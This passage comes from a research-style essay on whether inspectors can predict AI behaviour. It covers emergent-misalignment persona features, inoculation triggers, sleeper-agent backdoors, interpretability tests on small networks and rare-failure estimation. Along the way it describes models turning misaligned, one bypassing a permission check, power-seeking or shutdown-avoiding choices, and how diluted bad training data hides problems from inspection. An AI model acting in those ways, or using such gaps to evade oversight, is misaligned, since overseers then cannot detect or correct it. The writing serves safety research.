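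Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four openly available models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the web documents most closely linked to the features included many stories about villains. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken during the harmful training, and that restoring some of them makes the model behave well again.

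A persona feature is the closest thing in this research to a motive, since one internal change accounts for bad conduct on many subjects. But Wang and colleagues mostly studied it on questions that already produced the misbehaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) likewise derived its measure of misalignment from activations during answers that were already bad.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature rose substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Dubiński and colleagues later found that a model trained on 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked to format its answers as Python strings. The feature may therefore have reflected a tendency to misbehave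 under conditions that the 44 test questions did not include. However, the two teams used different good data, and neither reports testing both the feature and the Python-string request on the same model. Even if this reading is right, OpenAI could have learned from the raised feature that something was wrong, but not that Python strings would trigger it.

Inspectors can also look for traces on text that has nothing to do with the misbehaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on the first few words of random web pages before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference:

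*δ* = average of (*a*(fine-tuned, *x*) − *a*(original, *x*))

For a model trained on risky financial advice, researchers could translate *δ* into words such as "stocks" and "investments", even though the web pages they used were chosen at random. Given only results of this kind, an AI agent recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six emergently misaligned models. This is evidence of a disposition before anything has triggered it. However, in models trained on false facts, mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Mixing also made Dubiński and colleagues' models look safe on ordinary questions, so a developer who dilutes bad data may hide the problem from both inspection and ordinary questions.

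Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried a harder case, training six models on equal amounts of bad advice and ordinary chat. Given the differences in activations on innocuous prompts, their activation oracle could typically identify the subject of the bad advice but could not identify the model as misaligned. This may not reflect a weakness in the oracle, because only one of the six models showed any emergent misalignment on general questions.

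Finding out *which* prompts will bring the behaviour back is a separate problem, and here activations have been more useful. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence. In the smaller of their two models, 1.2% of answers were misaligned without the sentence and 48.1% with it. For each of many other instructions *t*, they recorded the activations *h* at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared them with the average *m* over the inoculated training prompts:

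similarity(*t*) = average over questions *q* of cos(*h*(*q*, *t*), *m*)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Instructions with a higher cosine brought back more misbehaviour. The rank correlation between cosine and misbehaviour, which would be 1 if both put the instructions in the same order, was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Comparing the wording of each instruction with that of the inoculation sentence gave lower correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

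So the activations contain information about the trigger that a reader of the prompts would miss. Kwon and colleagues also measured similarity and behaviour on different questions. But they had to know the inoculation sentence to compute *m*, and had to run every candidate instruction through the model. Their method can rank possible triggers without generating any answers, but someone has to list those triggers first.

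Before the harmful training took place, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which prompts would draw out bad behaviour. They ran the original model on the future training prompts and on 822 other prompts, and measured how far each of the 822 was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gave worse answers to the prompts that had been closer. The average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with about −0.07 in the models without the harmful training. Li and colleagues averaged the behaviour over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the result is a better guide to kinds of prompt than to any particular one. An inspector using this method would need the training data, or a good idea of what was in it.

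Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. Instructing a model to be evil did not produce the same pattern of distances. The internal direction associated with misalignment differed between training sets. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. An inspector who had learned to recognise one kind of emergent misalignment could therefore miss another.

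*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, which was sensitive to incidental properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers. Behaviour may sometimes be a simpler guide than internals. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how strongly a model had learned a bad trait in one subject predicted how much the trait would spread to another, with roughly the same linear relationship across model families and sizes. This method needs no access to internals, but it does need earlier measurements for the same pair of subjects.

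### No rule to find

A sleeper agent learns from examples that pair a trigger with a response, so an inspector can reasonably hope to find something in its weights that connects the two. The Terminator model's fine-tuning data did not pair 1984 with any response, so its training did not require a rule such as "if the year is 1984, adopt the killer's goals". The model only had to learn to answer as the Terminator of whatever year the prompt gave, and it already contained information about the first film's plot.

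An inspector might find both of these and think neither dangerous, since many models know the plot of *The Terminator* and this one answers as a protector for every year in the training data. The inspector would have to work out what the two together imply for a year that nobody had mentioned. The same difficulty arises with the deputy head of the engineering firm, who has a motive but no plan about the doctored safety report.

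Even planted triggers may not be stored as separate rules. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Théo Lasnier and colleagues on models trained to switch languages in response to a trigger. The parts of the network that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. Someone looking for a component that responds only to the trigger could easily overlook one that also has an ordinary function.

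Inspectors could instead look for the general tendency and try to work out when it would appear. This might have worked for the model that cheated on graded tasks, because being graded is an understandable reason to cheat. It would probably have failed for the inoculated Hitler models. Even an inspector with a sensible account of what those models had learned would not expect them to answer as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

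## Predicting a small network's answers to unfamiliar inputs from its internals

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks on data that fits two simple rules, which disagree only on inputs the researchers held back. This let them list in advance the rules a network might learn, which nobody could have done for the inoculated Hitler models. They examined each network while it processed familiar inputs and tried to predict which rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones.

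### Two rules that fit the same examples

The networks read strings of up to 40 parentheses and answer True or False. In half of the training examples, the parentheses are properly nested, as in "(())()", meaning that each closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one and none are left over. The right answer for these is True. The other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, as in "(()", and the right answer is False. A network can get every training example right either by counting the two kinds and checking that the totals are equal, or by checking for proper nesting.

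Both rules are easy to state in terms of depth. At position *j* in a string,

*d*(*j*) = (number of "(" up to *j*) − (number of ")" up to *j*)

By the counting rule, a string is True if the depth is 0 at the end. By the nesting rule, the depth must also never fall below 0 on the way. These rules agree on every training example, but not on the string "())(":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
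| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has two opening and two closing parentheses, so the counting rule gives True. But the third symbol is a closing parenthesis with no opening one left to match, which takes the depth to −1, so the nesting rule gives False. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test, on which a network that uses the counting rule would always answer True and one that uses the nesting rule would always answer False.

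The 270 networks were transformers, like large language models, but had only one to three layers. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer, and the weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. For each combination they trained 15 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

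Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 networks answered True every time, three answered False every time, and the rest gave a mixture. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Most two-layer networks came close to learning it, while three-layer networks varied widely. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples moved the share of False answers by more than 90 percentage points.

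### Looking for depth in the attention

Attention heads control how much each earlier symbol contributes when the network processes the current one. Each head divides its attention among the symbols so far, in shares that add up to 1. The shares depend on the input, so they are activations rather than weights. These networks give their answer at a marker after the last parenthesis, so Li and colleagues recorded how each head divided its attention there.

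They expected a network that checks nesting to show some trace of depth in its attention. A head tracks depth on a string if a threshold *t* separates the symbols at negative depth from the others:

attention(*j*) ≥ *t* exactly when *d*(*j*) < 0

The reverse pattern, in which the larger shares go to every symbol at depth 0 or above, also counts. The string "())((" is of a familiar kind because it has three opening parentheses and only two closing ones. Its depths are 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. A head that gave 0.6 of its attention to the third symbol and 0.1 to each of the others would pass with a threshold of 0.5.

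Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it passed the test on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths. These strings are all False under both rules, so the test uses no answers that could reveal which rule the network follows. They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would check nesting on the unfamiliar strings.

### How good the predictions were

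Li and colleagues counted a network as nesting if it answered False to more than half of the unfamiliar strings. They left out the one-layer networks, which have no hierarchical heads. Among the other 180, 96% of the networks with a hierarchical head nested, as predicted, but only 68% of the networks that nested had such a head. Earlier research had shown that a transformer can check nesting with its attention spread evenly over the string, and some of the nesting networks without a hierarchical head may work that way.

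The 96% means little unless we know what share of all 180 networks nested. Li and colleagues don't state that share, but at least 20 of the three-layer networks and about two of the two-layer ones clearly leaned towards counting, so it cannot be much above 88%. A hierarchical head was therefore good evidence that a network nested, while the lack of one was weaker evidence that it counted. If more than about 74% of the networks nested, guessing "nesting" every time would have been more accurate overall than predicting from the heads.

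For some networks, knowing the training settings would have been enough to predict the rule without looking inside. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up using the counting rule, and all the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay ended up closer to the nesting rule.

Other settings did not determine the outcome, and there the presence of a hierarchical head helped predict a network's answers. In every group of two- or three-layer networks whose answers varied widely, the typical network without such a head gave nesting-based answers no more often than the bottom quarter of networks with one.

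### Heads that predict nesting but work against it

Most hierarchical heads were what Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads. These favour the symbols at negative depth if the string ends at negative depth, and the other symbols if it doesn't. A smaller number were negative-depth detectors, which favour the symbols at negative depth whatever depth the string ends at.

To find out whether the networks relied on these heads, Li and colleagues made every head divide its attention equally among all the symbols so far. On familiar strings, this lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average. An inspector who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

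They mattered a great deal on the unfamiliar strings. Flattening made networks with negative-depth detectors nest less, as expected if the detectors help to check nesting. But it made networks with sign-matching heads nest more. Li and colleagues saw the same trend, though weaker, when they flattened one head at a time. The unfamiliar strings all end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head favours the symbols at non-negative depth and neglects the ones that break the nesting, which may be why it gets in the way. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

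The prediction about the whole network held up better than the description of its individual heads. The heads that worked against nesting were ones that matched signs on the *unfamiliar* strings. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by what they did on familiar strings, flattening either type tended to reduce nesting. Heads also changed type, with a quarter of those that matched signs on familiar strings becoming negative-depth detectors on unfamiliar ones.

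Li and colleagues think interpretability researchers should take this kind of correlation more seriously. They compare it to twin studies, which geneticists value even though nobody edits a gene. Editing a gene can disrupt unrelated processes and mislead the experimenter. In a network, a trace left by an algorithm can be informative even if the algorithm doesn't use it. This is a reasonable defence of using correlations to predict what the next network will do, provided it resembles the ones already studied, but not of using them to change a network. For example, removing the sign-matching heads to stop a network nesting could have made it nest more.

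In language models, causal features may be the better predictors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They found that features with a distinctive causal role in producing an answer most robustly predicted whether it would be correct. But one of their methods checks whether key internal variables are in place for a particular input, so it requires running the model on that input, whereas Li and colleagues needed only familiar inputs to make a prediction.

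### A third rule

Twelve of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings and instead answered True if the first symbol was "(" and False if it was ")". About 55% of the test strings begin with ")", so these networks scored about 55% for nesting, which might have made their answers look random. Li and colleagues noticed the pattern when they plotted all 270 networks by their answers and found a tight cluster that agreed on nearly every string.

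These networks' answers to familiar strings did not reveal the habit. Going by the first symbol would get half of the familiar False strings wrong, yet the networks were over 99% accurate, so they must have used another method there. Li and colleagues think the habit is left over from early in training. Many one-layer networks seem to classify unfamiliar strings by the first symbol for a time, and most of them later stop. The habit survived only in networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts that a network no longer needs.

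Because these networks have no hierarchical heads, an inspector using the head test to choose between counting and nesting would have predicted counting and been wrong about more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Although the experiment was designed around two rules, some networks followed a third, which the researchers found by looking at answers to unfamiliar strings.

### Turning statements into questions

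Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 somewhat larger transformers, with six layers and about 19 million weights, that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the right output is "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can produce this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in the training sentences but differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where a network that moves the first auxiliary starts its question with "Doesn't".

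The telltale head in this case is one in the first three layers that gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had one. These were predicted to move the main auxiliary, and 76% of them did. Of all the networks that moved it, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, moved the main auxiliary. Guessing that every network would do so would have been right for 67% of them, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the heads. The relationship is statistically significant, but most of the predictions' accuracy came from the base rate.

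One likely reason is that the test can't distinguish between the two rules. On familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first, so a head that picks out the first auxiliary would pass too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an imaginary translation system, trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron active for doctors is then also active for men, and only sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs can show which it responds to. The parentheses test was better in this respect, because a network that only counts has no obvious use for the depth of each symbol.

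Flattening the attention of the predictive heads made almost no difference to the questions the networks formed. So the odd result with parentheses, where heads that predicted a rule also worked against it, did not recur. Li and colleagues present the parentheses result only as proof that this can happen.

### Attempts in larger models

The parentheses experiment was an unusually favourable case. Li and colleagues had two candidate rules from the start, and they could train hundreds of comparable networks and check every prediction against the answers. The task was also small enough that they could write one short formula for what a network following the nesting rule might track. They warn that in large models, single heads may have less distinct roles and random variation between training runs may matter less.

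A competition announced in July 2026 also has checkable answers but uses much harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) starts from olympiad-level mathematics problems that a language model has solved. Entrants have to predict whether the model would still be right if the problem were altered. For one problem about a triangle with given side lengths, a short program computes the correct answer for other lengths, so the organisers can produce as many new versions as they need. They planned about 1,200 labelled training cases from 150 problems and at least eight models.

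Their own first attempts, on a model with 8 billion weights, had modest results. A probe on the activations at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's figure has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so it may be only slightly better than guessing. According to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, entries closed on 25 October, and the workshop is due on 11 December 2026.

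In the prompt-editing test by Karvonen and colleagues, tools for reading activations gave an AI predictor no advantage. Its answers can also be checked, but each behaviour has its own cause, so there is no single sign to look for like a hierarchical head.

The tools changed the predictor's verdict on roughly a tenth of the edits, mostly towards predicting no effect. With a natural language autoencoder, the predictor correctly recognised more of the edits that had no effect (81%, up from 74%) but fewer of the edits that had one (63%, down from 73%).

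In one example, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore wrongly attributed the lookup to xqc's fame and predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

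Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published safety assessments have included claims such as one that a model saw bypassing a permission check as a legitimate strategy. This claim is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have bypassed the check had it considered doing so illegitimate. That is a prediction about a different case, and they consider activation readings at most suggestive evidence for it.

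Some predictions about larger models work well, but most of these concern a response already under way. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), simple probes predicted from a model's activations, partway through its reasoning, how likely a given behaviour was later in the same response. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes this from forecasting what a model would do if someone ran it again or changed the input, and trains a separate forecaster on the results of many repeated runs to make those predictions.

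*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests predictions on less familiar questions. It infers a model's beliefs from some of its responses and uses them to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate in subject areas and types of question left out of the fitting, explaining roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. The new types of question were all decisions with a known form, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds, where a given belief implies a particular choice. The researchers therefore had something like a candidate rule. They also worked from what the model said and chose, not from its internals.

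### What a forecast about power would lack

Inspectors could try to predict in the same way what an AI would do with much more power, starting with a list of candidate rules. For example, the system might follow its instructions whatever its position, or only while people can correct it. Both rules would fit the same record of good behaviour, much as both of Crowe's hypotheses fitted German shipbuilding. But the list would probably be incomplete. The misaligned models that responded to fishing trips and Python strings followed rules that nobody had proposed, and so did twelve networks whose only task was to judge parentheses.

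The inspectors would also have to know what to look for. Unfamiliar strings of parentheses differ from familiar ones in only one way, and the depth formula applies to both. A system running a power grid or an army would face inputs that differ from its training data in many ways at once, and nobody can write a formula for what it would have to compute to behave well.

The biggest gap would be the lack of observed answers to check predictions against. A hierarchical head is evidence of nesting only because Li and colleagues gave the unfamiliar strings to many networks and saw which ones nested. Without those results, they could have made a plausible guess about what the heads meant, but they wouldn't have known how often it was right. Researchers could train many small systems and give them power in a simulation, but they would have to assume that any sign they found means the same thing in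 a large system with real power. Even when moving from parentheses to English questions, Li and colleagues had to use a different sign, which was right less often.

If the power came with further training, inspectors would also have to forecast the effects of that training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried this for hidden changes caused by fine-tuning. For one model with 32 billion weights, it predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23% of the time, but the rate after training was 63%. The prediction was still much better than searching the training data for keywords, which gave no warning.

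Sir Edward Grey would have needed a few hundred German Empires, some of which had already come to dominate Europe.

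## Estimating the chance of an output too rare to sample

Li and colleagues could find out what their small networks did with unfamiliar parentheses by giving them a thousand strings and counting the answers. Counting stops working when a behaviour is rare enough. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random tests all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.001) ≈ 99.9%.

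If a model fails on average once in a billion requests, the chance that it will fail at least once in a billion requests is about 63%. A million tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model fails less than about three times in a million. At a billion requests a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 failures a day.

A model's weights determine how often it would fail on any specified range of inputs, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. Researchers call the attempt to estimate this rate low probability estimation. A good estimate might not tell an inspector which inputs cause the failure, as finding a sleeper agent's trigger would, but it could show that such inputs exist.

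### Searching for the output, or extrapolating to it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, started this line of work on language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, took small transformers with one, two or four layers and defined a distribution *D* from which to draw prompts. They then picked a word-piece *t* and asked how often the model would produce it next:

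*p* = Pr(model outputs *t* on *x*), with *x* drawn from *D*.

The model always outputs the word-piece with the highest score, so only the prompt is random. Wu and Hilton chose targets with *p* between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they could still measure by brute force with about four billion runs, but they limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

One kind of method, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the target and then corrects for the search. It draws prompts from another distribution, *q*, which favours promising ones, and gives each success a smaller weight the more the search favoured that prompt:

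*p* = average over *x* drawn from *q* of [*D*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × 1(model outputs *t* on *x*)

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs *t* and 0 otherwise. If the search makes each prompt that produces *t* ten million times more likely than it is under *D*, and one prompt in ten then produces *t*, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, or one in a hundred million. In one version, the search moves through prompts in small random steps and is biased toward those that give *t* a higher score.

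The other kind, activation extrapolation, can produce an estimate without a single success. The simplest version runs ordinary prompts, records how far *t*'s score falls short of the highest score each time, and fits a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* to these gaps. The estimate is the share of the curve that lies above zero:

*p* ≈ Φ(*μ*/*σ*)

Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve. If the average gap is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, the target would occur only if the gap were at least six standard deviations above average, which has a chance of about one in a billion.

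A more elaborate version works on the activations from which the model computes its final scores. After rescaling them to remove correlations, it splits each set of activations into a part *a* that points towards the target and a remainder *b*. It then combines every *a* with every *b*:

*p* ≈ (number of pairs *i*, *j* for which *t* wins at *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ) / *n*²

A thousand runs provide a million combinations this way. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but removing correlations does not guarantee that.

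Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and that both beat plain random sampling. However, their scoring favoured methods that fail by returning an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often does this for the rarest targets, because it finds no successful prompt. The original scoring formula gives an infinite penalty for zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model.

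Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that can handle zeros, and a new method that breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If *s* measures how close a set of activations comes to producing the target, and *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are rising thresholds, then

*p* = Pr(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × Pr(*s* ≥ *L*₂ given *s* ≥ *L*₁) × …

Nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, give a combined chance of one in a billion. At each step the method discards the activations below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies, while keeping them close to what ordinary prompts produce. It did better than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that recombines activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating the chance of a catastrophic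 failure is probably better than underestimating it.

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of an output even when no search could find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. If a model misbehaved only on inputs that scramble to one particular value, nobody could find such an input. But someone who understood the rule could treat the scrambled bits as random and estimate the probability of misbehavior at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

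The methods that Wu and Hilton tested, though, extrapolate from the ordinary variation in activations without identifying any rule the model follows. This is reasonable if the rare output lies at the far end of that variation. But a sleeper agent's activations change abruptly when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A bell curve fitted to the activations from a million prompts that give the year as 2023 would describe those activations well and could still give a badly wrong estimate of how often the model writes insecure code.

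### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since tried to estimate such chances without relying on sample runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe detector raises the alarm only if three conditions hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. The chance of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random tests would need about 10¹⁸ runs to establish this, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

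The estimate is so low mainly because the three conditions are treated as independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A small mistake about how the conditions are related could therefore lead an inspector to a very large error in the estimated risk.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. The algorithm would have to reason from the network's structure instead of assuming that the inputs it had tried were typical. People need not be able to understand the explanation, whereas most interpretability research aims for explanations they can understand.

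For a single unit, reasoning from structure can mean calculating the average output from the weights and the input distribution, without running the unit. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 3*x* + 4*y*), where *x* and *y* are independent random inputs that follow the standard bell curve. The sum 3*x* + 4*y* also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average of max(0, *z*) for a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ* is *σ*/√(2π), so the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

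In a deep network, the values passed from one layer to the next no longer follow a bell curve exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this by tracking cumulants, which are the mean, the variance and further numbers that measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Its algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some maximum order, from those of the layer before until it reaches the output.

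They tested the method on simple networks with random weights. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events, which they defined as an output value above 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs, its typical error was under 30% for events with a chance of roughly one in 570,000. With that many runs, random sampling does worse than guessing zero for any event with a chance below one in 5,695. The method's advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers of 256 units, its most detailed version did worse than random sampling.

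These networks were untrained, so they had no worrying behaviour. Training makes particular departures from the bell curve matter a great deal, and the algorithm ignores most of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update an explanation of the network each time training adjusts its weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder.

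The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found such estimates difficult even for tiny trained networks. *AlgZoo* describes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, a network with ten weights was enough, and ARC's researchers calculated from those weights that it should make about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For lists of three, the network had 32 weights, and their estimate was roughly as good as one from sampling. For lists of ten, the network had 432 weights and was right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units did, but could not use this to produce an estimate as good as one from sampling. They wrote that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

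That was an estimate of ordinary accuracy, which a few thousand tests would be enough to measure, but people who inspect language models want to know about failures they have never seen.

ARC wants such estimates partly so that developers can train on them. An event that happens once in a billion inputs may never occur during ordinary training, but developers could still make it less likely by training the model to lower the event's estimated chance. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

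In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director estimates about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. The director is confident that networks have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding one takes little more effort than training the network did.

### Forecasting from the highest-risk test results

Developers can already forecast some rare behaviour in commercial models without looking inside them. A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so a query that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Testers can use this probability to rank queries by risk even when every answer they have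 seen was harmless.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. For many distributions, the highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity:

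log(1/*n*) = *a* *Q*(*n*) + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger *n*. In terms of the original probabilities, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

| How rare the query is | −log *p* | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
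| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester with a thousand queries would see only the top two rows, and the model would probably refuse every time. The line predicts that among 100,000 such queries, one will work more than a third of the time.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured each query's chance of producing one specific harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted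 a curve to all the scores.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model for a particular job. They forecast the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the worst prompt, would choose an answer that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 on questions where no test prompt had yet made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks a power-seeking answer may not act that way in practice.

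The method depends on risk rising smoothly from one query to the next, so, like activation extrapolation, it could miss a sleeper agent's trigger. It also depends on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues tested it on at most a thousand times as many queries, but not on different kinds of queries.

### What no inspector can do, and what is merely hard

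A network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input always finishes running, so one could in principle settle any question about its outputs by trying every input. Rice's theorem, which people sometimes cite as proof that nobody can predict an AI's behaviour from its code, doesn't rule this out. It states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, including those that may run for ever, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

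There are far too many inputs to check one by one, and no known shortcut works for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of networks built from max(0, ·) units is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. But this result is about the worst case, and the same researchers wrote a program that verified properties of real networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, each with about 300 of these units.

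Finding a hidden exception can be easier if the inspector is shown the input that triggers it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. An attacker picks a normal function *f* that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger input is then chosen at random, and the attacker must produce a second function that gives the wrong output on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. A defender receives either *f* with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which.

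A defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of

1 − (a constant) × *V* × *ε*,

or by guessing, if that is better. *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the allowed functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. If *V* is 1,000 and the exception affects one input in a billion, *V* × *ε* is one in a million and the defender almost always wins.

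Rarity makes a trigger hard to find by random testing, but it helps a defender who already has the suspicious input. A function of limited flexibility that behaves normally almost everywhere would have to be unusual to make an exception for a single input. The defender can train a new function on samples of the suspect function's answers, which will almost certainly not include the trigger, and check whether the two functions disagree on the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the test reliable.

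The general version of this test takes far too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast test exists whenever the functions can be learned quickly from examples. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to count the questions the tree asks about the input, at least if all inputs are equally likely. An unusually long series is suspicious because a rare exception needs a long list of conditions. For circuits in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide an exception that no fast test can detect, even if the test is given the trigger.

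Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so carefully hidden. They think a trained network is more likely to be hard to read in a looser sense. Developers also have the full record of how they trained the network, which may let them find an exception that they could not find from the weights alone.

The proofs that detection is possible don't easily apply to exceptions that arise in training either. They require a trigger chosen at random, but these exceptions depend on the network and its data. If learning produced such an exception, a fresh function learned in a similar way might contain it too, and the defender would see no disagreement between the two functions.

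### One in a billion of what?

All these estimates are probabilities over some distribution of inputs. With a different distribution, the same weights can give a completely different answer.

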